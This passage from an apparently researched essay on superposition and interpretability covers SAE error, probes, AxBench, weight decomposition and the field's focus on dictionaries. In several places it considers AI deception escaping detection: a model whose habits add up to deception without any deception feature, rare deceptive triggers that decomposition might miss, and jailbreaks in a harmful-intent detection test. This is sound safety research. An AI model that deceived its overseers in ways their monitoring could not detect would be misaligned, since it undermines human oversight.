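The constant $c$ is the lowest error that a dictionary of this kind would reach, however large. The nonlinear part of the error stayed about the same across the sizes tested, and $c$ was larger than it. If the fit is right, some linear error would therefore also remain at any size, which is what dense structure would produce. But $c$ is an extrapolation, and in some other layers the nonlinear part shrank slightly with size.

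A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part of the error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer of the features the original autoencoder missed, though the differences are small. A stronger algorithm for choosing latents reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so the encoder is probably not its main cause. Both parts damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part can't be dismissed as harmless noise.

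Some of the linear error is a failure of fitting. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 9B's activations on clinical text alone. They left a smaller residual than general-purpose dictionaries did, and less of it was linearly predictable. With fewer topics to cover, they could use more latents for features that the general dictionaries missed. The remaining error was mostly nonlinear, and nobody has a good account of that part. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on LessWrong, argues that newer dictionaries have made latents easier to interpret but have not improved our understanding of the error, and that the error may be irreducible.

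These explanations have different consequences for the claim that superposition is the central obstacle. If the residual consists of missing features, the obstacle is still superposition, and the field needs better dictionaries. If it is dense, sparse methods are unsuited to it, but a small dense subspace might be easy to describe another way. If it is nonlinear, researchers need a different account of the network's representations. The evidence suggests a mixture, in proportions that depend on the layer and the dictionary.

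### Rules and goals that no feature encodes

A feature dictionary that reconstructed a network's activations perfectly could still omit something important, because a system can follow a rule or pursue a goal that it doesn't encode anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued this in *Styles of Mental Representation*, against the assumption that computation requires representation. Lewis Smith applied the argument to lists of features in his essay on the strong feature hypothesis.

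The argument relies on the same regress that Smith raised about concepts. Someone choosing a legal chess move may picture the board, but they then have to choose a legal move on the imagined board. The explanation must eventually end with a process that produces legal moves without looking up the rules. Dennett would say that such a process represents the rules tacitly.

Smith's main example is the chess program AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It might prefer move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep found better positions after A. We can observe the choice, and we may be able to read some judgements about positions from the network. But the reason for the choice is the whole search, which may not be stored anywhere.

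Goals can be tacit too. Many animals behave as if they were trying to maximise the number of their descendants, but they need not represent that goal, because many separate habits together have this effect. Similarly, a model's habits could add up to deception without any deception feature, in which case someone who checked every feature on the list would find nothing wrong.

AlphaZero is limited as evidence about language models because programmers wrote its search procedure explicitly. Smith said he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. He used AlphaZero only to show that tacit representation is possible.

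Addition in a language model is a milder example. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found some latents that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promote answers ending in 5. Other latents promote answers of roughly the right size. Almost none represented the full answer until the last layers. The model adds correctly, but the graphs show a set of heuristics rather than a single procedure for addition.

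The example supports Smith's point about lists, because someone who read the descriptions of these latents one at a time would not find the rule. But the graph explains how the model gets the answer by showing how the heuristics combine. So tacit representation is less of a problem for a method that also studies the connections between features.

### Features as the first step towards circuits

Defenders of the approach also reply this way to Mendel and Smith, noting that nobody proposed to stop at a list of features. Ameisen and colleagues describe their team's work as two steps, first identifying the features and then the circuits through which they interact. The safety claim in the 2022 paper was likewise about whether deception features take part in certain circuits. On this view, a direction's placement matters because of the weights that read it, and researchers will understand the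 placement when they understand those weights.

The reply is fair, but it weakens the claim that superposition is the central obstacle. If features are only the first step, undoing superposition is necessary for explaining the network, and how central an obstacle superposition is depends on how much work remains afterwards. *Circuit Tracing* suggests that a lot remains.

Attention is the clearest example of what would remain unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs take as given which earlier tokens the model attends to at each position. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction comes from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that token. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the token after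 the earlier "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this gap made the graphs "essentially useless".

A complete list of features would not explain how the network uses them. Whether one token attends to another depends on pairs of features, one from each token. With about a hundred active features per token, there are about 10,000 pairs for every two tokens, and each attention head weights them differently.

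Inactive features can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question, and latents for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model makes something up about an unfamiliar person, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" latents were inactive. But the graphs show only active latents, and tens of millions are inactive on any prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues also warn that a dictionary with no reconstruction error on its training data could still compute its outputs differently from the model. They tested this by changing activations in both the corrected replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Results were better for single steps, where the graph's estimate of how strongly one latent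 influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the original model.

Defenders can attribute some of the remaining difficulties to superposition itself. Superposition creates interference weights, which make it harder to interpret the connections between features that hold across all prompts. Attention is harder to explain this way. Researchers may need features to describe what an attention head responds to, but they can't learn how the head combines those features just by listing them.

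In their reply, the defenders also assume that researchers can find features before circuits. Smith suggested that circuits may instead be the basic objects, and features a byproduct they sometimes produce. Methods that decompose a network's weights instead of its activations allow for this possibility. If Smith is right, superposition would not be the first obstacle, because researchers would need to understand some of the computation before they could tell which directions to list as features.

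## How much can be learned without undoing superposition?

Whether researchers need to undo superposition depends on what they want to know. One confirmed example is enough to show that a model has a worrying representation, but showing that it has none requires an account of everything it represents. Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of features because they wanted to be able to guarantee this kind of absence.

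Suppose a model has ten worrying features and a method has an independent 30% chance of finding each one. The method finds at least one of them 97% of the time, but it finds all ten only about six times in a million. If the model has a single worrying feature, the method misses it 70% of the time, so finding nothing is weak evidence that the model has no worrying features.

Many safety measures can rely on individual features without a complete list of what a layer contains. For example, a company that sees a deception feature fire while its model reports on its own work can stop and investigate. Amodei's target of detecting most problems doesn't require a complete list either.

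### Reading a concept that someone has named

A probe looks for one named concept, and superposition does not stop it from working. Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores feature 1 along $W_1 = (1, 0)$ and feature 2 along $W_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The reading along $W_1$ is $x_1 + 0.6\,x_2$, so feature 2 interferes. But a probe can read along any direction, and with $p = (1, -0.75)$ the reading is

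$$p\cdot h = x_1\,(p\cdot W_1) + x_2\,(p\cdot W_2) = x_1.$$

Training finds this direction from labelled examples, as long as some of them contain feature 2. Nobody has to know that feature 2 exists or what its direction is.

Features missing from the probe's training examples can still interfere with its reading. Suppose the layer also stores a third feature along $W_3 = (-0.6, 0.8)$. The probe's reading is then $x_1 - 1.2\,x_3$. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, the reading is −0.2 and the probe misses the concept. Feature 3 would have disturbed a reading along $W_1$ only half as much, so training the probe to cancel the interference in its examples made it more sensitive to interference from feature 3.

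A probe in a layer with 1,000 dimensions can usually cancel interference from up to 999 other directions exactly. That may be enough for the kind of text someone cares about, but the probe cannot cancel interference from a million features on every possible input.

A simpler method subtracts the average activation over examples without the concept from the average over examples with it. Features equally common in both groups cancel, and the difference points along the concept's own direction, $W_1$. This difference in means doesn't correct for interference, but it is still useful because the best direction for reading a concept need not be the best direction for changing it.

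### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared such methods with sparse autoencoders on 500 concepts, in two layers of each of the Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They took the concepts from published labels of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, they had a language model write 72 passages that contain it and added 72 passages without it. The test passages included harder cases, in which a related word appears in a different sense.

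They set two tasks, detection and steering. In detection, a method must tell passages with the concept from passages without it. The score is the probability that a random passage with the concept ranks above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In steering, a method must make the model bring the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero.

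| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the labelled passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
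| Counting words in the passage | 0.914 | not applicable |

The latents' poor detection score comes mostly from their labels. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled passages to pick the best latent for each concept from the same dictionary, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They also attribute the poor score partly to the latents' labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

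The detection task was also fairly easy, since counting words without any access to the model did about as well as the best latent. High scores on it are therefore weak evidence that a method can recognise something like deception, which has no characteristic vocabulary.

The linear probe is nearly the best detector but steers worse than the latents. The two-dimensional example suggests a reason. The probe's direction $(1, -0.75)$ points 37 degrees away from $W_1$ because part of it only cancels feature 2. Adding that direction to an activation therefore adds something besides the concept. Difference in means, which ignores interference, steers better than the probe. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and features in a real layer might differ from the example in other ways.

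Prompting did best at steering, and it requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Its use as a safety measure is limited because it depends on the model following instructions.

### Probes under difficult conditions

Dictionaries might be more useful when labelled data are poor. If a latent already represents the right concept, a classifier should need few examples to find it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. Their dictionary probes selected the latents that differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a classifier on those. The competing methods used the activations directly.

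They also avoided the common practice of trying many versions of a method and reporting whichever does best on the test data, which exaggerates the method's value. For each task, they picked the best method using separate validation data, once with dictionary probes among the candidates and once without. The difference in test scores is what a practitioner would gain from having the dictionary.

Kantamneni and colleagues found no such gain on average. With plenty of balanced data, the selection procedure chose a dictionary probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and overall performance fell slightly. They then reduced the training set to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and the dictionary made no meaningful difference. They also flipped up to half of the labels at random, and in a direct comparison a dictionary probe did no better than ordinary logistic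 regression.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight tasks in which the test data differed from the training data, and ordinary probes often did better there too. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". On the same kind of score that AxBench used, a latent for mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. It did not fire on the French phrase at all. The latent tracked an English phrase, although someone who trusted its label would have expected it to track the concept.

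An earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues had slightly favoured dictionary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that its baseline was too weak, because it combined information from all the tokens in a text in a way that suits latents but not raw activations. On 60 tasks, dictionary probes won 2.2% of the time when both kinds of probe read only the last token. They won 19.6% of the time when they could combine all the tokens in this way and ordinary probes still read only the last one. When ordinary probes could also combine tokens, by a method better suited to activations, dictionary probes won 8.7% of the time.

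These results show that people can read many named concepts without a dictionary. They are weaker evidence about whether dictionaries find the network's real features. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even the true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, because ordinary probes already do well.

### A better result for steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because it relied on poor labels. They relabelled the latents using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They labelled a latent with a tag if it fired on many tokens in posts with that tag and on few in other posts. They kept only tags with at least 50 posts, removed latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and used the 50 best matches.

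Steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents scored about as high as LoRA's reported score in AxBench on several of the forums. Prompting still did better overall, but most of the gap closed on the rating of how well the answer includes the concept. The result also held in a layer not used to tune the method.

The LoRA score is not directly comparable because it comes from the AxBench concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not measure LoRA on their own topics. Their topics seem easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. They also picked the best matches in a large dictionary, whereas AxBench sampled concepts without regard to how well any latent matched them. The experiment therefore shows that some carefully chosen latents steer well, but not that latents steer as well as LoRA on the same concepts.

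Researchers train sparse autoencoders without labels so that they don't have to decide in advance what to look for. Choosing the latents with labelled posts gives up that advantage, because the method can then find only topics that users have tagged. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model, and they think it is mainly useful in research, for confirming that a latent's label is right.

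### What nobody thought to look for

Defenders of dictionary learning can accept all these results and reply that they concern the wrong task. To train a probe for deception, someone must first think of deception and collect examples of it. Olah worries most about features that nobody has thought of, and methods that start from named concepts will not find them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised methods need the concepts in advance, and suggest that supervised methods and dictionary learning can complement each other.

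AxBench illustrates this, since its 500 concept names came from a dictionary. Supervised methods are cheap enough to cover a very long list. Generating an example for AxBench cost less than $0.00006, so 144 examples for each of 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. Wu and colleagues released directions for all 16,000 concepts in a Gemma Scope list, but that list also came from a sparse autoencoder.

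Kantamneni and colleagues found some evidence that latents can help researchers notice things they weren't looking for. One of their tasks used a well-known collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that fired on ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and those sentences often were ungrammatical. By a majority vote of three language models, 25% of the labels were wrong. In another task, distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's, a latent for punctuation scored well, which led the researchers to notice that the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

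In both cases they later got the same result from an ordinary probe. When they ran the probe for AI writing on a large body of other text, it was most active on punctuation, which exposed the flaw just as the latent had. So a probe can reveal something unexpected about its own training data, but only for a question that somebody has already posed.

This supports a limited version of the defenders' reply. Researchers can take candidate features from a dictionary and then test for each one with a probe. The dictionary need not be complete or faithful for this, because a wrong candidate only wastes some time and a right one is a discovery. But an incomplete dictionary can't rule out other unexpected features. The living-room latent shows that even a feature in the dictionary can go undetected in some of the places where it matters.

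### Decomposing the weights

One family of methods splits up the network's weights, which requires neither a list of names nor a list of feature directions. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models (2025)* motivates this approach by pointing out that dictionaries have not produced a unique way to divide a model into reusable mechanisms, since latents can split and their geometry often remains unexplained. If training stores mechanisms in the weights, it makes sense to look for them there.

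The most developed version is adversarial parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied to a language model. It writes each weight matrix $M$ as a sum of simple pieces,

$$M = \sum_c u_c v_c^T + \Delta.$$

Piece $c$ measures how far the incoming activation points along $v_c$ and writes that amount along $u_c$. The matrix $\Delta$ holds whatever the pieces leave out, and training keeps it small. There can be more pieces than the weight matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

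A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training pushes these numbers down, so that few pieces count as important at a time. It also checks that the unimportant pieces really are unimportant by running the model with altered weights,

$$M' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^T + m_\Delta\Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1, \quad 0 \le m_\Delta \le 1.$$

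A piece with $g_c = 1$ has to stay, while a piece with $g_c = 0$ can be removed fully, partly or not at all. The model's output should be almost the same for every allowed choice. Since nobody can test every choice, training uses random ones along with ones an optimiser finds by searching for those that change the output most.

This is a stricter test than deleting all the unimportant pieces at once. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so both could count as unimportant under the weaker test. But the stricter test shows that both are important, because deleting only one changes the output by 5.

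The stricter test also discourages the splitting that affects dictionaries. Suppose seven directions $d_1, \dots, d_7$ of length 1, evenly spaced around a circle in a plane, represent the days of the week, and the weights pass this plane on unchanged. Two pieces are enough, one for each axis. A decomposition could instead use only one piece per input by having a separate piece $d_i d_i^T$ for each day. On a Monday, Monday's piece alone gives the right output, $d_1$. But the other six pieces count as unimportant on that input, so it must be possible to leave them on, and all seven together give $3.5\,d_1$. This output is far too large, so the decomposition does not survive training.

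Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving the method half, one, two and four times the original number of pieces. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, whereas the number of latents that transcoders used grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This is the best evidence so far that the number of parts in a decomposition can be independent of how many the researcher allows, though it comes from one small model.

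### What the weights of a small model contain

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the matrix that represents tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its other 24 weight matrices into pieces. About 10,000 of these pieces were in use, and on average 205 were important for each token.

The pieces are about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents, and they also cover attention, the largest gap in attribution graphs based on transcoders. Several attention heads in the model's second layer attend to the preceding few tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one pair of pieces that spans the heads. When they removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens collapsed in all the heads that had shown it. They also edited a single piece by hand to change which emoticons the model predicts.

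In that same layer, each of the six weight matrices uses fewer pieces than the activations' 768 dimensions. The four attention matrices use 15, 48, 226 and 97 pieces, and the other two use 462 between them. The layer could still have superposition, because one piece can act on many features. But these counts suggest that a layer can have far fewer mechanisms than features passing through it, which would make the weights' explanation shorter. The first and last layers each use about four times as many pieces as this layer does.

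How well the pieces account for the model depends on the test. Bushnaq and colleagues express a loss in prediction quality as the point in the original model's training when it predicted text equally well.

| Which pieces are active | Loss | Equivalent share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
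| Important pieces only | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8–12% |

For comparison, they cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents that reached 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. Their own figures are for replacing all four layers at once, but the comparison is rough because the models differ so much in size. Their method needed fewer active parts than transcoders trained on the same small model to reach the same loss, but that advantage disappeared when they trained both methods on the same objective.

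### Where interference comes back

Weight decomposition does not need a list of features, but superposition still affects it. When features share dimensions, an activation interacts slightly with many pieces of the weights that are unrelated to the input. Bushnaq and colleagues expect these interactions to outnumber the causally important ones, and they need estimates of causal importance to tell the two apart.

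A piece can also do two jobs. They saw signs that some pieces took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the reading along $v_c$ was positive or negative, like the two features that share one dimension. To discourage this, they added a penalty under which each use of a piece costs more if the piece is used often. If a piece is fully important on $n$ tokens, the penalty is proportional to

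$$n\log_2(1+n).$$

If one piece does two jobs, each on 1,000 tokens, its penalty is about 21,900. Two separate pieces have a combined penalty of about 19,900, so training favours the split. Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim this is the best measure of simplicity, and they regard finding a principled one as an open problem.

The most serious difficulty is that removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces wrecks the model. When the optimiser took 20 steps to find the combination whose removal would change the output most, the difference from the original output (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25. A model that guessed uniformly among all 50,277 tokens would differ by at most 10.8.

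Some of this may be unavoidable. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy case in which the optimiser can combine many tiny interference terms from inactive circuits into a large change, even though the decomposition looks right. They suggest requiring only as much robustness as researchers need for the removals they would actually perform. That is sensible for understanding or editing a model but less satisfactory for a guarantee, because they also think robustness is what lets explanations of single inputs add up to an account of the whole model, and they don't know how much is enough.

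Even so, the method answers the defenders' reply better than probes do, since nobody has to name a concept before it finds a piece. It also accounts for all of the weights in the matrices it covers, because the pieces and $\Delta$ add up to them exactly. A mechanism in those matrices that never operates on the training text must therefore still be somewhere in the sum. But the method may not isolate it, because training gives no reason to separate a mechanism that no example uses. The mechanism could lie in $\Delta$ or across pieces that do other work. A rare trigger for deceptive behaviour could be missed in this way.

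Scale is the other limit. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (2025)*, which introduced the direct predecessor of this method, tested it on toy models with known mechanisms. Researchers moved from there to a language model in less than a year, but commercial models have far more than 67 million parameters.

### Training with sparse weights

Researchers can also train networks to be easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues list training with sparse weights, features and attention among the methods that aim for interpretability by design. Sparse weights help with the problem of interpreting connections between polysemantic neurons, such as one with five meanings connected to another with five. If each neuron keeps only 10 of its 1,000 incoming weights, there are fewer connections to explain, and the network has less room to spread each feature over many neurons.

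This reduces superposition during training, so it supports the view that superposition is the obstacle. Like the penalty that removed superposition from the toy models, it may also raise the loss. If a sparse model performs worse than an ordinary one that uses the same compute, companies have little reason to deploy it, and anything researchers prove about it applies only to that model. Within those limits, it would be a strong answer to the defenders' reply, because someone who can read the whole network does not need to name what to look for in advance. But sparse activations alone did not make neurons readable in experiments by Bricken and colleagues, so one kind of sparsity may not be enough.

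### Bounding what a description leaves out

A guarantee may not require a complete list if someone can show that the missing parts are too weak to matter. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research programme with this aim. It draws on renormalisation, a set of techniques that physicists use to describe a system at a coarse scale. A theory of a magnet, for example, need not follow every atom. The description leaves out fine detail, whose remaining influence is either small or absorbed into the coarse variables.

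A simple case shows what such a bound would do for a network. Suppose a safety check reads an activation along a direction $w$ of length 1, and a dictionary rebuilds the activation as $\hat h$. Then

$$w\cdot h = w\cdot\hat h + w\cdot(h-\hat h), \qquad |w\cdot(h-\hat h)| \le \|h-\hat h\|.$$

Suppose the listed features give a reading of 0.2, the alarm sounds at 1, and the residual is never longer than 0.5. Then unlisted features cannot set off the alarm, no matter what they represent or how many of them the residual contains in superposition.

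Current dictionaries are far from supporting such an argument. If a dictionary explains 65% of the variance, the length of the residual is typically about 59% of the activation's distance from the average activation. The limit on the residual's length would also have to hold for every input, including the unusual ones on which dictionaries do worst, and later layers can amplify a small error. Weight decomposition has an advantage because its leftover $\Delta$ is a fixed matrix, so one can calculate its largest possible effect on any activation of a given length. But the argument would also need a limit on the combined effect of all the pieces that the method treats as unimportant on each input, and the optimiser's results show that this effect can be very large.

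Greenspan and colleagues don't claim that neural networks obey the physicists' equations, and they hope for guarantees "or at least diagnostics" of when fine detail can be ignored. In physics, distance or energy gives a natural order from fine to coarse. No one has established what plays that role in a language model, and they expect that it may be a combination of several quantities. They compare a sparse autoencoder's size to such a scale, since a latent for scientists in a small autoencoder can split into latents for Einstein and Turing in a larger one. But they doubt that a single setting like size is the right measure.

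## Did the idea commit the field to dictionary methods too early?

Researchers first decomposed the weights of language models about three years after *Toy Models of Superposition*. They spent much of the time in between on sparse autoencoders. Critics can blame the idea of superposition for that focus, since it made learning a dictionary of features look like the obvious next step.

The charge could mean three things. Researchers may have accepted the theory before testing it on real networks. They may have put too much effort into one of the three routes that Elhage and colleagues proposed. Or they may have spent money and researchers' time on larger dictionaries before finding out whether dictionaries recover a network's features.

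### From toy models to 34 million latents

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, describes the turn to dictionaries using the historian Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which researchers share a set of concepts and methods until they run into too many problems that these can't solve, and the field enters a crisis. Sharkey thinks polysemantic neurons caused such a crisis in interpretability. Researchers had made little visible progress on them for several years, and had not agreed on their cause, when Elhage and colleagues published the toy models. Researchers could then quickly turn to sparse dictionaries as a remedy because neuroscientists had been using them since the 1990s. Sharkey co-wrote an early report on sparse autoencoders and now works on decomposing weights, so he has had a stake in both approaches.

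| Date | Step | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Elhage and colleagues publish the toy models and propose three routes | Up to a few hundred synthetic features |
| Late 2022 | Sharkey and co-authors propose sparse autoencoders as a remedy | Mainly toy data |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues train dictionaries on a one-layer language model | Up to 131,072 latents |
| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues train dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet | Up to 34 million latents, about 12 million of them live |
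| August 2024 | Google DeepMind releases Gemma Scope | More than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 |

The complaint about the theory is largely fair. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how much their results would carry over to real networks. By May 2023, Olah was describing Anthropic's interpretability research as focused on trying to resolve superposition. Gurnee and colleagues published evidence from the Pythia models that same year, but did not consider all of it conclusive.

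Researchers can act on a hypothesis before proving it, and building a tool that relies on the hypothesis can be a good way to test it. But the test works only if they would recognise a failure, and the habit of calling latents "features" made failures harder to recognise. For example, Amodei's count of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet included latents that never fired in testing.

The evidence that dictionary methods dominated the field is mostly testimony. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, wrote that they and much of the field had put a lot of energy into the method. Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader Neel Nanda for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours,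 described the field as growing from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Many of them must have joined when dictionary methods were the main ones available.

Researchers had good reasons to choose dictionary methods. A dictionary leaves the original model unchanged, and Anthropic's early attempts to change the network itself had not eliminated polysemantic neurons. Those attempts covered only a small part of what could be tried, but the researchers did not ignore the alternatives.

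Some of the researchers who scaled dictionary methods support the complaint about scaling. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, wrote that his team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had made "significant tactical errors". The team had judged its dictionaries by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been a clear success, but nobody knew what to conclude from an error that was smaller but not zero. In the six months after Bricken and colleagues' paper, the team learned that the method still worked on large models, but learned little about whether it led to an interpretable account of any activation.

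Not all of this money was wasted, because Google DeepMind's spending on Gemma Scope also paid for much of the evidence against the method. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in Gemma Scope's dictionaries, and Wu and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues used them for their unfavourable comparisons. Few academic groups could have trained dictionaries on that scale themselves.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

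Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders after trying to use them for a practical task, detecting users' harmful intent. Lewis Smith, one of the two lead authors, had questioned the strong feature hypothesis the year before. The detector had to work even when a request came with a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to make the model drop its safeguards. The researchers expected a classifier based on a few latents to pick up the relevant concepts and ignore accidental patterns in the training data, and so to handle unfamiliar requests better than an ordinary probe.

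They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts, using activations from one layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that did not appear in the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question.

An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where guessing scores 0.5. The best single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents together fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

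The residual, which is the part of the activations a dictionary fails to reconstruct, accounts for some of the difference. A linear probe trained on a dictionary's reconstruction instead of the original activations scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones. The dictionaries therefore discarded information that the probe needed to generalise.

A dictionary could not have beaten the linear probe, which left almost no room for improvement. Smith and colleagues would have counted a near tie as a good sign, but only some of the retrained dictionaries came close to matching the probe. They could not tell what had gone wrong, but guessed that there were several causes. The dictionaries might lack the right latents, or harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do badly.

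The dictionaries did help the researchers clean their data. One latent responded to question marks, and it was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts because only the harmless set contained questions. Removing such flaws also improved the data for the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understates what the dictionaries contributed.

Smith and colleagues said that this experiment alone would not have changed their plans. Other groups had similarly disappointing results in steering, probing and making models forget knowledge, and most of the successes with clear baselines involved simple concepts or contrived settings. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool. It moved to other problems, such as comparing two versions of a model and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. It also speculated that the field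 was somewhat "over-invested" in the method.

The timing of these results supports the complaint that testing came late. As recently as February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues noted that there were few negative results on practical tasks, and that the positive studies each examined a single example, with baselines of varying rigour. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers, who had hoped the dictionaries would do better, described being repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. Sharkey dates a second crisis to these months and calls the account by Smith and colleagues the last straw.

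### Known features that autoencoders miss

Results on practical tasks don't settle whether dictionaries find a network's real features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using synthetic data with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation vector was the sum of about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity to it above 0.8.

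When every feature was equally common, three of the four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. One of them found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on every input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

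A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without finding their features because it has so many directions to choose from. In a plane with twelve latent directions spaced 30 degrees apart, every point lies within 15 degrees of one of them, so a single latent can explain at least $\cos^2 15^\circ \approx 93\%$ of the point's squared length, wherever the true features point. Covering 100 dimensions this closely takes far more directions, but the autoencoder has 3,200 and can combine 20 at a time.

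The synthetic test is hard because its features interfere with one another. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 19 other active features of strength 1 disturb the reading of any one feature by about $0.1\sqrt{19} \approx 0.44$. A language model with thousands of dimensions may have much less interference. But TopK succeeded when all features were equally common, so the data contained enough information to find the directions, and the other three methods failed for some other reason. TopK also came closest to the true directions on a benchmark with more realistic correlations between features.

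Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They derived an exact formula for the solution that a sparse autoencoder learns, and found that the autoencoder generally can't fully recover the true features unless they are extremely sparse. They proposed reweighting the reconstruction loss to favour the true features, and reported that this makes latents more interpretable.

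This result shows a gap in the original argument for dictionaries. If separating features requires much more sparsity than packing them together, then dictionaries, the standard tool for undoing superposition, can fail on a layer that is in superposition. In Elhage and colleagues' account, features had to be sparse for a network to pack them together, and it was natural to assume that the same sparsity would let a dictionary separate them.

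### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on real activations, mainly from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Nobody knows the true features there, so they compared ordinary dictionaries with ones in which part of the autoencoder stayed random:

- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change, and only the encoder learns when to activate them.
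- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.
- In the frozen encoder, a random direction determines which inputs activate each latent, and training adjusts only its threshold and its output direction.

If the usual scores measure whether a dictionary has learned a network's features, trained dictionaries should beat all three by a wide margin. The table gives the results for one kind of autoencoder with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time. Probing measures how well one latent, or five together, can detect a concept such as the topic of a news story. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without altering others. For example, an edit might change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer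 for the language Parisians speak as French.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
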